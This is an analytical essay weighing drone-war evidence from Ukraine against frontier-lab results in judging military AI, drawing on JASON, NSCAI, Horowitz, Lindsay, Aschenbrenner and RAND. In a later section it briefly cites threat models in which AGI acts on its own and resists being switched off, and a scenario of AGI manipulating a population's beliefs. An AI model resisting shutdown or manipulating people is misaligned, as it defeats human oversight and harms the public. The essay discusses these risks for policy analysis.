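# Drone warfare in Ukraine and frontier-lab results as rival evidence about military AI

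## Two kinds of evidence about military AI, and what officials believed before 2022

Military AI is software, most of it now produced by machine learning, that armed forces use to find targets, steer weapons, sort intelligence and advise commanders. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the officials who pay for it have had two kinds of evidence to judge it by. One is the war, in which both sides fly drones with some AI on board. The other is the work of frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. The two kinds of evidence often concern different systems, and people who rely on the war tend to see a useful but limited tool, while people who rely on the laboratories tend to expect much more from the technology.

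### A model on a drone and a model in a data centre

The typical weapon of the war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Both are vulnerable to electronic warfare, which here mostly means jamming a drone's radio link or satellite navigation. One answer to jamming is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch, usually to a target that a person has already picked. Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Terminal guidance and automatic target recognition are both forms of narrow autonomy, in which a machine performs one bounded task without general reasoning.

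These systems usually rely on a neural network. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Pentagon by an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, describes how one works. The first layer of "neurons" takes in the pixels of an image. Each later neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum, z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, through a non-linear function such as max(0, z). Without that function, any number of layers would reduce to one. The last layer has a neuron for each category, such as tank, truck or nothing, and gives each category a probability. To train the network, engineers show it labelled pictures, measure the error E, and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. They repeat this over the whole data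 set many times. A chip on a drone only runs the trained network on each new frame.

A trained network can be very small. JASON's example was SqueezeNet, which matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the winner of a 2012 image-recognition contest, with a fiftieth of the parameters. After further compression, SqueezeNet took up 470 kilobytes, against AlexNet's 240 megabytes. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), reports that Ukrainian manufacturers also train small models, using small data sets, so that they can run on small, inexpensive chips. The firms build these into standalone modules, sometimes with a camera, which fit anything from an FPV drone to a gun turret on a ground robot. Such a model handles only what its training data covered, so when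 the enemy changes its camouflage, someone has to collect new pictures and retrain it.

A general-purpose model is a large model, usually a language model, that people can use for many tasks without building a new one for each. The biggest run on racks of processors in data centres, and users reach them over a network. A drone under jamming cannot rely on that connection, which is one reason language models are better suited to headquarters. There they can form part of a decision-support system, software that merges battlefield data and proposes targets or actions to human commanders. This division can change, however. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress had set up, noted that companies were packing more computing power into specialised chips so that consumer devices could run complex models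 locally.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. JASON defined it as a machine that can "successfully perform any task that a human might do", and also expected it to set its own goals. A system could meet the first definition without meeting JASON's.

### Strike reports and benchmark scores

The battlefield record consists of strike reports, video, captured equipment and interviews. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. These people know the systems better than anyone, but some of them also sell the systems, and armies and firms are more willing to publish footage of hits than of misses. Ukraine also has no legal definition of autonomy, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often call a drone "autonomous" when they mean that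 it is unmanned or has one automatic function. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system much more narrowly, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The advantage of the battlefield record is that it shows how systems perform in uncontrolled weather against an opponent who is trying hard to make them fail.

A laboratory demonstration is a published result or release from an AI developer, shown outside combat, such as a benchmark score, a new model, or a machine beating a champion at Go. JASON described the ordinary machine-learning version, in which researchers gather data they consider representative of the world, train on part of it, and report accuracy on the rest. The usual measures are precision and recall. If a recogniser marks 100 objects in the test images as tanks, 90 of them correctly, and the images contain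 120 tanks, its precision is 90/100, or 90 per cent, and its recall is 90/120, or 75 per cent.

JASON warned that the data may not represent the real world well enough, and that some real-world errors are much worse than others. In the example, ten false alarms lower precision by the same ten points whether they are boulders or ambulances. Benchmarks for general-purpose models follow similar logic, with exam questions or programming tasks in place of pictures, so both warnings apply to them too. But while nobody can rerun a strike, outsiders can often repeat a laboratory test or try the released model themselves.

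JASON's discussion of self-driving cars shows how much a judgement based on laboratory progress can differ from an engineer's. Early in the study, the group wrote that policy now held such cars back more than technology did. In its chapter on military uses, it was far more cautious, writing that performance was only now becoming acceptable in benign environments and that a tactical ground vehicle would take at least a decade of challenging work. The group observed that a system that meets 80 per cent of the need may be good enough to sell, but that many defence applications need the other 20 per cent as well.

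### Three beliefs and the people who hold them

"Taking military AI seriously" can mean at least three things, and an official can hold any of them without the others.

The first belief is that narrow autonomy is worth buying. Someone who holds it is committed to buying guidance modules, target recognition and the data to train them, but need not have any view about where AI is heading.

The second is that general-purpose models are worth adopting as tools, which someone can believe while thinking AGI is a fantasy. One such tool is the Pentagon's NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Collen Roller, an Air Force computer scientist who helped build it, told an industry summit that senior leaders worried about invented answers, but that many people were using it for basic chores.

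The third belief is that AGI needs planning for. People who want to win a race to AGI share this belief with people who fear one, though their plans are very different. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress chartered, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to a separate article in The Washington Times (2024). At the forum behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), held in the US Capitol in September 2025, policymakers instead discussed warning signs of more general systems and what the government could do now about misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

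It also matters which officials hold a belief, because they make different decisions. Defence ministries write requirements and sign contracts. The armed services decide what units train with and carry. Legislators control funding and can order studies, and heads of government settle questions that no single ministry is responsible for. NSCAI argued in its draft that AI strategy involved so many departments that only the White House could lead it. A colonel's enthusiasm for guided drones is therefore weak evidence of a president's view of AGI, and vice versa.

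### What officials had heard by February 2022

Any claim that the war changed officials' minds requires knowing what they believed before it. The record of those beliefs is mostly American, and much of it is advice to officials rather than their own words.

By 2016, the third belief had modest support at the level of heads of government. The White House science office acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI called this very promising, though a recommendation for research was still far from a defence plan.

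The Pentagon's research office had consulted JASON with AGI expressly in mind. In its statement of work, the office argued that existing robots coped badly outside structured settings, and that to build versatile ones "we must develop the science base" for general machine intelligence. In response to the office's four questions, JASON said that the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence had generally not arrived, since progress kept coming one domain at a time. It said machines could reason and plan in some large, uncertain, open settings, such as city driving, but without any element of general intelligence. JASON also concluded that scientists did not understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust, though it saw considerable potential in machines that model a user's goals. It judged the methods for verifying that AI agents would behave as intended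 to be immature.

JASON delivered the study in January 2017. It wrote that the field of AGI had "high visibility, disproportionate to its size or present level of success", and that most computer scientists thought talk of an existential threat "at best uninformed". Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who briefed the group, was already among the best-known computer scientists taking that threat seriously. JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and give significant support to AI that augments people.

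Two of JASON's arguments for this verdict bear on how to interpret a drone war. The first concerned weapons and platforms that already had some autonomy, including a carrier-launched unmanned aircraft, a submarine-tracking ship and a South Korean sentry robot. JASON concluded that these were not even a small step towards AGI, because following complicated rules in response to complicated sensor data is different from choosing one's own goals. The second concerned a 1997 *New York Times* article, which had predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". When that victory came in 2016, JASON judged that it resulted from combining neural networks with massive search and reinforcement learning, not from a breakthrough in general cognition. The group therefore discounted both weapons and laboratory successes as signs of AGI.

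Even so, JASON's first finding was that AI would be integral to most future defence systems. JASON reviewed the five elements of the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to regain a technological edge over major rivals, and concluded that none depended on AGI. One of the five was autonomous weapons able to operate under electronic warfare, close to what Ukrainian engineers were trying to build a few years later. JASON also urged the Pentagon to look for breakthrough uses of AI in small embedded devices.

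JASON's scepticism, however, was about AI as it then stood. It recommended a modest AGI portfolio because the field was "not currently" advancing rapidly, but conceded that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI. One question it considered beyond the machines of the time was whether a passer-by in a street scene would put money in an accordion player's bag. It thought a large enough data set might one day let a network discuss that plausibly. General-purpose models now do so routinely, so the concession has held up better than the scepticism. Still, JASON had seen only unclassified basic research and had heard mostly from academics.

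Three months after the study, the Pentagon acted on the first belief. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), dated 26 April, Deputy Secretary Robert Work ordered a new team to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software was to detect and classify objects and alert analysts, and the team was to add it to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The task was narrow. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, listed 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Maven later grew much larger, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports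 that even its early tools were used in the fight against ISIS and won strong praise from intelligence users. Narrow AI therefore had a combat record, at least in analysing video, more than four years before the invasion of Ukraine.

Interest extended beyond Washington. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), part of a research programme that received funding from the Dutch defence ministry, examined the implications of AI for small and medium-sized forces.

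The last big American statement before the war was NSCAI's final report of March 2021. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce had picked the commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Work, the founder of Maven, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect the economy and national security. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, the commission warned that the Pentagon risked losing the next big war if it didn't field AI quickly.

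The commission was less enthusiastic about general AI than its tone might suggest, though more so than JASON. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, said that an "age of deployed AI" had begun but that systems to date had shown only "narrow and deep competencies". The January draft went further, saying that breakthroughs towards more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States should study and work towards them anyway. The same chapter contained a reason to doubt that timetable. Five years earlier, the commissioners wrote, few would have predicted systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's. They cited the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

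By February 2022, the United States had backed the first belief with money, a programme and a congressional commission. Officials had hardly had to decide anything about the second. As late as October 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, described working on classified networks as life in a "barren wasteland", normally without language models, according to The Washington Times. The third belief had some support as a research topic but very little in defence planning.

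This makes later scepticism hard to interpret. At the same 2024 summit, Colonel Isaac Faber, director of the Army's AI integration centre, said that AI researchers were pursuing a "general purpose thinking machine" they had not adequately defined, and that the Pentagon was interested in the useful by-products of their research. Faber may have drawn that lesson from Ukraine. But JASON had given the Pentagon much the same advice in January 2017, so a wartime remark like this cannot by itself show that the war changed anybody's mind.

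## The view that the war shows where military AI really is

People who think officials should learn mainly from the war point out that drones with fairly modest onboard software have changed how two large armies fight, while no army has yet fought with AGI. In their view, an official who waits for AGI, or puts the effort into racing towards it, gives up gains available now. Most of them are not sceptics about AI. The best known, Michael Horowitz, is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw Pentagon policy on emerging capabilities under President Biden.

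### Adoption before invention

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the case most fully in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which *Foreign Affairs* published on 26 September 2025. They had been making part of the argument since before the invasion, at least since January 2020, when they wrote about American officials' poor AI literacy for War on the Rocks, a defence website.

In 2025 they criticized the idea of a race to AGI. On that view, an AGI system could improve itself in several ways at once and soon surpass people. The first country to build one would gain the profits, scientific breakthroughs and military advantages, and could keep everyone else from getting them. If this is right, almost anything else a defence ministry does with AI is secondary.

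Horowitz and Kahn reply first that researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say where the finish line of a race to build it lies. They also argue that the leading language models of 2025 had many of the same weaknesses as those of 2022, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation, invented answers, and no long-term memory or ability to keep learning after training. They saw GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a normal advance. They concluded that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent.

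Horowitz and Kahn's historical argument depends less on the state of the models. Alessandro Volta built a battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later, and nobody captured the world market for electricity. Nicholas Otto invented the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but Ford, an American company, later dominated the car market because of how it made cars rather than its engines. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to follow the same pattern, with the largest gains going to whoever uses it most widely.

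In a podcast interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* in the autumn of 2025, Horowitz argued that a lead in AI would be hard to make permanent. He said being first helps most when a technology is very expensive and has no civilian buyers, as with stealth aircraft. AI's huge commercial market gives companies more reason to invest than any army could, so rivals keep competing and a country that falls behind can catch up. He also cited Prussia's defeat of France in 1870, when the Prussians relied on railways, rifles and the telegraph but had invented none of them.

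Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to provide AI training across the civil service, improve computing and data systems, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. Many of the uses they list are mundane, such as maintenance, logistics and acquisition paperwork. They think China is closer to this approach because its AI Plus programme aims for widespread adoption in specific industries by 2027, though they note that Beijing is also investing in AGI.

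To show how hard adoption is, they cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent of AI pilot projects never reach production. They attribute these failures to poor integration or to tools that do not fit the problem. But some of the tools may have been too weak, and in those cases a better model would help more than a better adoption plan.

Horowitz and Kahn accept the pursuit of AGI as long as it does not detract from near-term adoption. They concede that some of the best policies for AI leadership, such as support for research and electricity supply, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. In the same month, Horowitz was a lead author of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which suggests that he takes the subject seriously.

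Others have reached similar conclusions. Henry and Shattuck (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, summarised a conference where panellists agreed that the country that spreads AI best would probably win, and advised against making the short-term "AGI race" the top priority. This support is not fully independent of Horowitz's work, because the conference took place at his university and the report cites the *Foreign Affairs* article. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College publication, describes the American gap in military AI as institutional rather than technological.

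### Precise mass

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* bases its argument on electricity, engines and China. The war is relevant because of another of Horowitz's ideas, "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers.

He told the Council on Foreign Relations that three developments together produced it. AI and autonomy improved, precision guidance (now about fifty years old) spread around the world, and commercial factories learned to make the parts cheaply. As a result, almost any country, and some militant groups, can now carry out precision strikes.

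Horowitz said that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, fired drones costing $20,000 to perhaps $50,000 at American ships, and that the US Navy shot the drones down with $2 million missiles, which cost 40 to 100 times as much. A rich country can afford that against a militia, but Horowitz doubts that it could in a war with China or Russia. For decades the United States had bought fewer and fewer weapons at higher and higher prices, and it would quickly run out of them in a long war.

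Cheap weapons also call for different tactics. Iran's Shahed-136 drone can fly more than 1,000 kilometres but is much less sophisticated than a $3 million American cruise missile. An army fires such drones in salvos to wear down air defences so that its few expensive missiles can get through more easily. Horowitz therefore wants a "high-low mix" of cheap and expensive weapons, and does not expect cheap drones to replace everything else.

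Precise mass needs very little from frontier laboratories. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons, as Ukraine frankly shows," he said. He was not dismissing general-purpose models, because in the same answer he said that AI could change warfare even more than precise mass has, then described uses for tools like ChatGPT in logistics and paperwork.

### One interview about Ukraine and AGI

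Horowitz had discussed both subjects some months earlier, on 26 February 2025, with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*. ChinaTalk published the conversation as *EMERGENCY EDITION* and an edited version as *AGI and the Future of Warfare*.

Schneider said that technology executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic talked about AGI as a Manhattan Project moment, after which war would never be the same. Horowitz answered that this view rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that AGI is binary, so that capabilities jump on the day it arrives, when they might instead keep growing while people argue about whether the latest system counts. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption, which he thinks the history of military innovation contradicts. He worried that American companies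 would make the breakthroughs and China would put them to military use faster.

Schneider then asked Horowitz what test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz thought this was the wrong question about a general-purpose technology, which affects national power partly through specific uses and partly by making the whole economy richer. He added that it was unclear whether military gains rise in proportion to how advanced the AI is. If each improvement in the models brings a smaller military gain than the last, adoption deserves most of the attention, but if the gains suddenly increase at some point, laboratory results deserve much more of it.

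Joshi was enthusiastic about the evidence from Ukraine. Engineers had argued for decades that weapons would need autonomy to get through jamming, but this stayed theoretical until the war tested it at scale. He reported that terminal guidance raised hit rates well above those of an average pilot and took only about 30 minutes of training, which he thought important for European armies with few reserves. The war had also suggested why drone swarms were slow to appear. Drones that coordinate have to send signals, which an enemy can jam or hack, so it may work better for one person to oversee 50 weapons that never communicate with each other. A laboratory test without enemy jamming could easily have favoured coordinated swarms.

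Horowitz took AGI seriously in the same conversation. He said that if it were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it might produce materials that are harder to detect by radar, better batteries or new ways of finding submarines. This is hard to plan for because nobody can know in advance which of these will come, or when. He also thought armed forces were probably underestimating how quickly AI would advance.

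Neither Horowitz nor Joshi thought the lessons of Ukraine would apply directly to other wars. Horowitz expected a war over Taiwan to resemble Ukraine more in the general shift towards large numbers of cheap autonomous systems than in the particular weapons used. Joshi pointed out that in parts of the Donbas almost anything that moves is a Russian military vehicle. Target recognition would be much harder in a city such as Tallinn or Taipei, and Horowitz agreed that cities are the last place to expect autonomous weapons.

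### Judgment and salesmanship

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reaches a similar practical conclusion from very different premises. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he writes that technology cannot automate the whole "OODA loop", a standard military model in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. Sensors can now do much of the observing, and automated weapons can do much of the acting. Lindsay describes AI as a prediction machine that uses statistics to fill in missing data. He argues that nobody has automated the judgment that guides the whole loop, by which he means goals, values, norms and a sense of what matters, and that armies depend more on human judgment as they automate prediction.

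Lindsay expects this to last because of an argument from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". War is bargaining between people prepared to kill and die. Software has nothing at stake, and in Lindsay's view today's language models still cannot make real commitments to other people or to institutions. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero".

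That number depends on a demanding definition of AGI, under which one system must exceed human cognitive abilities in all areas. Under a weaker definition, AGI only has to match people across most cognitive work. Such a system could plan a campaign better than any human staff without caring who won, as long as a general supplied the aims. Lindsay's argument is a good reason to keep people in charge of those aims, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such a system will exist.

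Lindsay also argues that AGI stories contradict themselves, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. His example is Henry Kissinger's last book, which Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, co-wrote. The book predicts both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with very little uncertainty. The argument is loose, but the two predictions don't formally contradict each other, since an enemy may deceive a president while a missile still hits the building it was aimed at.

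His point about money is stronger. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion of investment in American data centres by 2029, and says that predictions of an AGI paradise and of an AGI apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. Defence contractors and acquisition offices also benefit when officials fear that China will reach superintelligence first. Although a seller's motive does not make a forecast false, it is a good reason to check what AI companies tell defence ministries and what drone makers say about the war.

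### Where Horowitz and Lindsay disagree

Lindsay accepts that AI has an important role in national security organisations, and both he and Horowitz want officials to spend less time on AGI scenarios and more on ordinary organisational problems. They disagree about how far AI will go. Horowitz thinks Amodei's timetable is uncertain but may be right, while Lindsay thinks the idea of AGI rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

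Horowitz and Lindsay would therefore worry about different mistakes. Horowitz fears that the Pentagon will adopt AI too slowly, and once said that it took more than 40 briefings to Congress to redirect 0.05 per cent of the defence budget to autonomous systems. Lindsay warns, among other dangers, of overconfidence in automation, investment in AI at the expense of people, officers who lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and a financial crisis if the AI boom collapses. A minister who followed Horowitz would spend much more on AI, and Lindsay would want to know what the ministry was cutting to pay for it.

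### The forecasts a year later

Both arguments included predictions about AI progress, and evidence from 2026 has cast doubt on some of them. In March, CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington defence think tank, found no sign that frontier progress was slowing. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up AI research.

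"Might" leaves room for Horowitz and Kahn to be right that superintelligence was not imminent in September 2025, but planners can no longer safely assume that it isn't. Their list of model weaknesses has held up less well. AI agents now work on some tasks for very long stretches without losing track of the task, so it is hard to see shallow reasoning as a lasting limit. Their expectation that the competition would probably last a generation also looks less certain. Their belief that progress comes in steps has held up better, but steps can come quickly, and they tended to treat "no single breakthrough" as if it also meant "not soon".

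Newport still held a view similar to Lindsay's near-zero estimate in September 2026, maintaining in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Lindsay expected any financial crash to come within a few years, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

The claim that adoption lags invention has held up well. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) drew on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts and on his own service as an Army aviation officer. He found that American military AI still consisted mostly of narrow applications that help people process data, and that drones still needed a lot of work from their pilots. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy ordered the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release, but according to an article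 in War on the Rocks, it left the method to later guidance.

Ukraine is no longer the only war that provides evidence about military AI. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped it combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Steckler concluded that AI had made the strikes much faster and more numerous but had not brought strategic success. This fits Lindsay's earlier warning about wars that AI fails to win, although a war can fail strategically for reasons unrelated to AI.

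### What would have to be true

The view that officials should learn from combat first, and treat AGI as a secondary matter, needs several claims to hold:

- **Wider use of existing AI would help armed forces more than better AI would.** Steckler's findings support this for the United States in 2026. The balance could change if new models can do work that no amount of integration would get from the old ones.
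- **Lessons from Ukraine apply to other wars.** The general case for cheap, jam-resistant weapons probably transfers. The performance of a particular drone over open fields may not.
- **Nobody gains a sudden lead in AI that rivals cannot match.** History favours this, but the technologies in Horowitz and Kahn's examples could not help to design their own successors.
- **Attention to AGI takes money or effort away from adoption.** This is the least developed part of the case. Horowitz and Kahn say that it must not happen, but they offer little evidence that it has, and they concede that many policies serve both purposes.
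- **Officials would have time to change course if AGI came early.** Steckler warns that an armed force which waits for a major war before adopting AI may find that it is too late. Someone who expects AGI soon can say the same about waiting for AGI before planning for it.

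## The view that general AI outweighs anything seen at the front

People who expect general AI to transform military power can accept nearly everything Horowitz says about drones, but they object that the war is evidence about the wrong systems. The hit rate of a terminal-guidance module over the Donbas is a poor guide to what a model that writes software or designs materials will do for an army. JASON made a related point in 2017 when it refused to count autonomous weapons as progress towards AGI.

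Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) limit their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, to systems that plan, reason and coordinate. They leave out "late-phase targeting", which is roughly what terminal guidance does. They accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but argue that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than any particular weapon. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a commercial navigation instrument that let European navies reach countries they previously could not. Horowitz and Kahn use similar history, of electricity and engines, to argue for adoption. This history is a good reason to watch general-purpose technology, but it does not settle whether officials should watch the inventors or the users.

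A war also shows only what armies have already fielded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard sketched the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Yet combat offered no evidence of the military importance of nuclear physics until August 1945.

The point about combat evidence is fair, but the analogy relies on a project that worked. The same paper mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to intercept incoming nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never produced a reliable shield. Promising laboratory work may or may not lead to a usable weapon, so the argument needs an explanation of how general AI would turn into military power.

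### Hacking, weapons research, planning and AI research

Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND described the cyber route to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Such a model might find enough flaws in an enemy's networks for a single strike to disable the enemy's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers would benefit more than defenders, because power and water systems often run unpatched software for years. Some cannot be shut down for an update, and others run software from firms that no longer exist.

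Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people tend to overestimate "magic cyber weapons", and that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, was really hard to achieve. But he was describing what is hard for human hackers. If the bottleneck is skilled labour, a million automated programmers would remove it. They would help much less if the difficulty is reaching an isolated machine or learning how a particular plant works.

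Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument about weapons research in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The argument concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

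Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He expected drones to matter too, including mouse-sized ones that would hunt down nuclear forces, but he thought a superintelligence would invent them.

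The coalition, however, fought with equipment that factories had already built and crews had already trained on. Even a brilliant tank design still has to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner's answer was that robots would automate the factories too, which adds a second uncertain forecast to the first.

Pruet and colleagues give a more careful example, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring a century of normal progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are useful as a nuclear deterrent only if enemies cannot find them. Before the last submarine first deployed, the science of detection would already be 50 years beyond where normal progress would have taken it by the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the evidence for it was thin in February 2026.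 AI was showing promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

Their argument about planning is more unusual. Some moves turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose rerouting supplies seems wise for five decisions and leads to disaster on the sixth. An opponent who can look six decisions ahead can use this to trap a staff that can reliably look only five ahead. A small improvement in foresight could therefore have a sudden effect. Drone footage might show the burning trucks but not why they were on that road. War is much less predictable than a board game, though, and uncertainty about what the enemy will do may limit how far ahead machines, as well as people, can usefully look.

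The last route, AI that improves AI, matters most to the case because it would speed up the other three. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, which together would do the work of a million people. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. Assuming only a tenfold speedup from that much labour leaves a lot of room for slow experiments and scarce chips, but the tenfold figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

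### Race, sabotage or plan

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, with a lead of a couple of years rather than a couple of months, so that they would have time to slow down for safety. He has a financial interest in being right about AI, since, according to Aalborg University, he founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his essay, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This is awkward for his strategy, which depends on governments treating AI as a security emergency.

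Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, and Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, who has also started a drone company. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China could see it from space and would respond. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They argue that this situation already exists and that states should stabilise it, for example by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

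*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race and sees promise in deterrence, but warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If laboratories became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Horowitz doubts that a state would start a war over AGI. It would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that second place is worthless, and that it knows exactly what to hit and when. He thinks leaders with doubts about any of this would rather try to catch up.

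As part of this strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make drones domestically. But they class designing military drones as a "tame" problem, one with clear criteria for success. They think it is harder to secure supply chains, reorganise armed forces around AI and keep meaningful human control over command. Horowitz could agree with much of that list.

Mitre makes a weaker claim than either Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks. He says only that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be profound enough to justify planning. He describes five problems. The first is a "wonder weapon", such as the disabling cyber strike. The second is a broader shift in the balance of power, for example between forces that hide and sensors that find them. AGI might also coach non-experts in making dangerous weapons, or act on its own and resist being switched off. Finally,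 the pursuit of AGI could itself cause a war, because states will act on what they believe their rivals are about to achieve. Only the first two problems are mainly about one military gaining an advantage over another, so officials would learn little about how to handle the other three even from a perfect record of what AI did for the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

On the second problem, Mitre concedes, citing a 2010 book by Horowitz, that being able to adopt a technology has mattered more in military history than making the first breakthrough. RAND and Horowitz therefore disagree less about adoption than about how much planning an uncertain but extreme possibility deserves. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that leaders prepare whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, since events could force decisions on them this decade. That is hard to dispute when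 the preparation is modest, but much more contentious when planning for AGI means launching a Manhattan Project or threatening to bomb data centres.

The view also has supporters inside the armed forces. Ben Zweibelson, a combat veteran who directs US Space Command's Strategic Innovation Group, published the article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* with Marine Corps University Press in February 2026. He predicts that almost everything now understood about modern warfare will be irrelevant by the 2030s, or the 2040s at the latest. He expects the current practice of human operators steering drones towards their targets to become obsolete quickly, though he does not discuss the war in Ukraine. He speaks only for himself, so the article is evidence that officers are reading and debating the idea, not that their services have adopted it.

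He expects battles to give way to "phantasmal war", in which an AGI destroys a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of his scenarios, China sends ships and drone swarms towards Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. Most of those who still want to resist seem to make little use of computers or certain social media. He does not explain how software could change so many minds so fast. He also defines AGI as greatly exceeding people in every relevant domain, and many of his conclusions follow from that definition.

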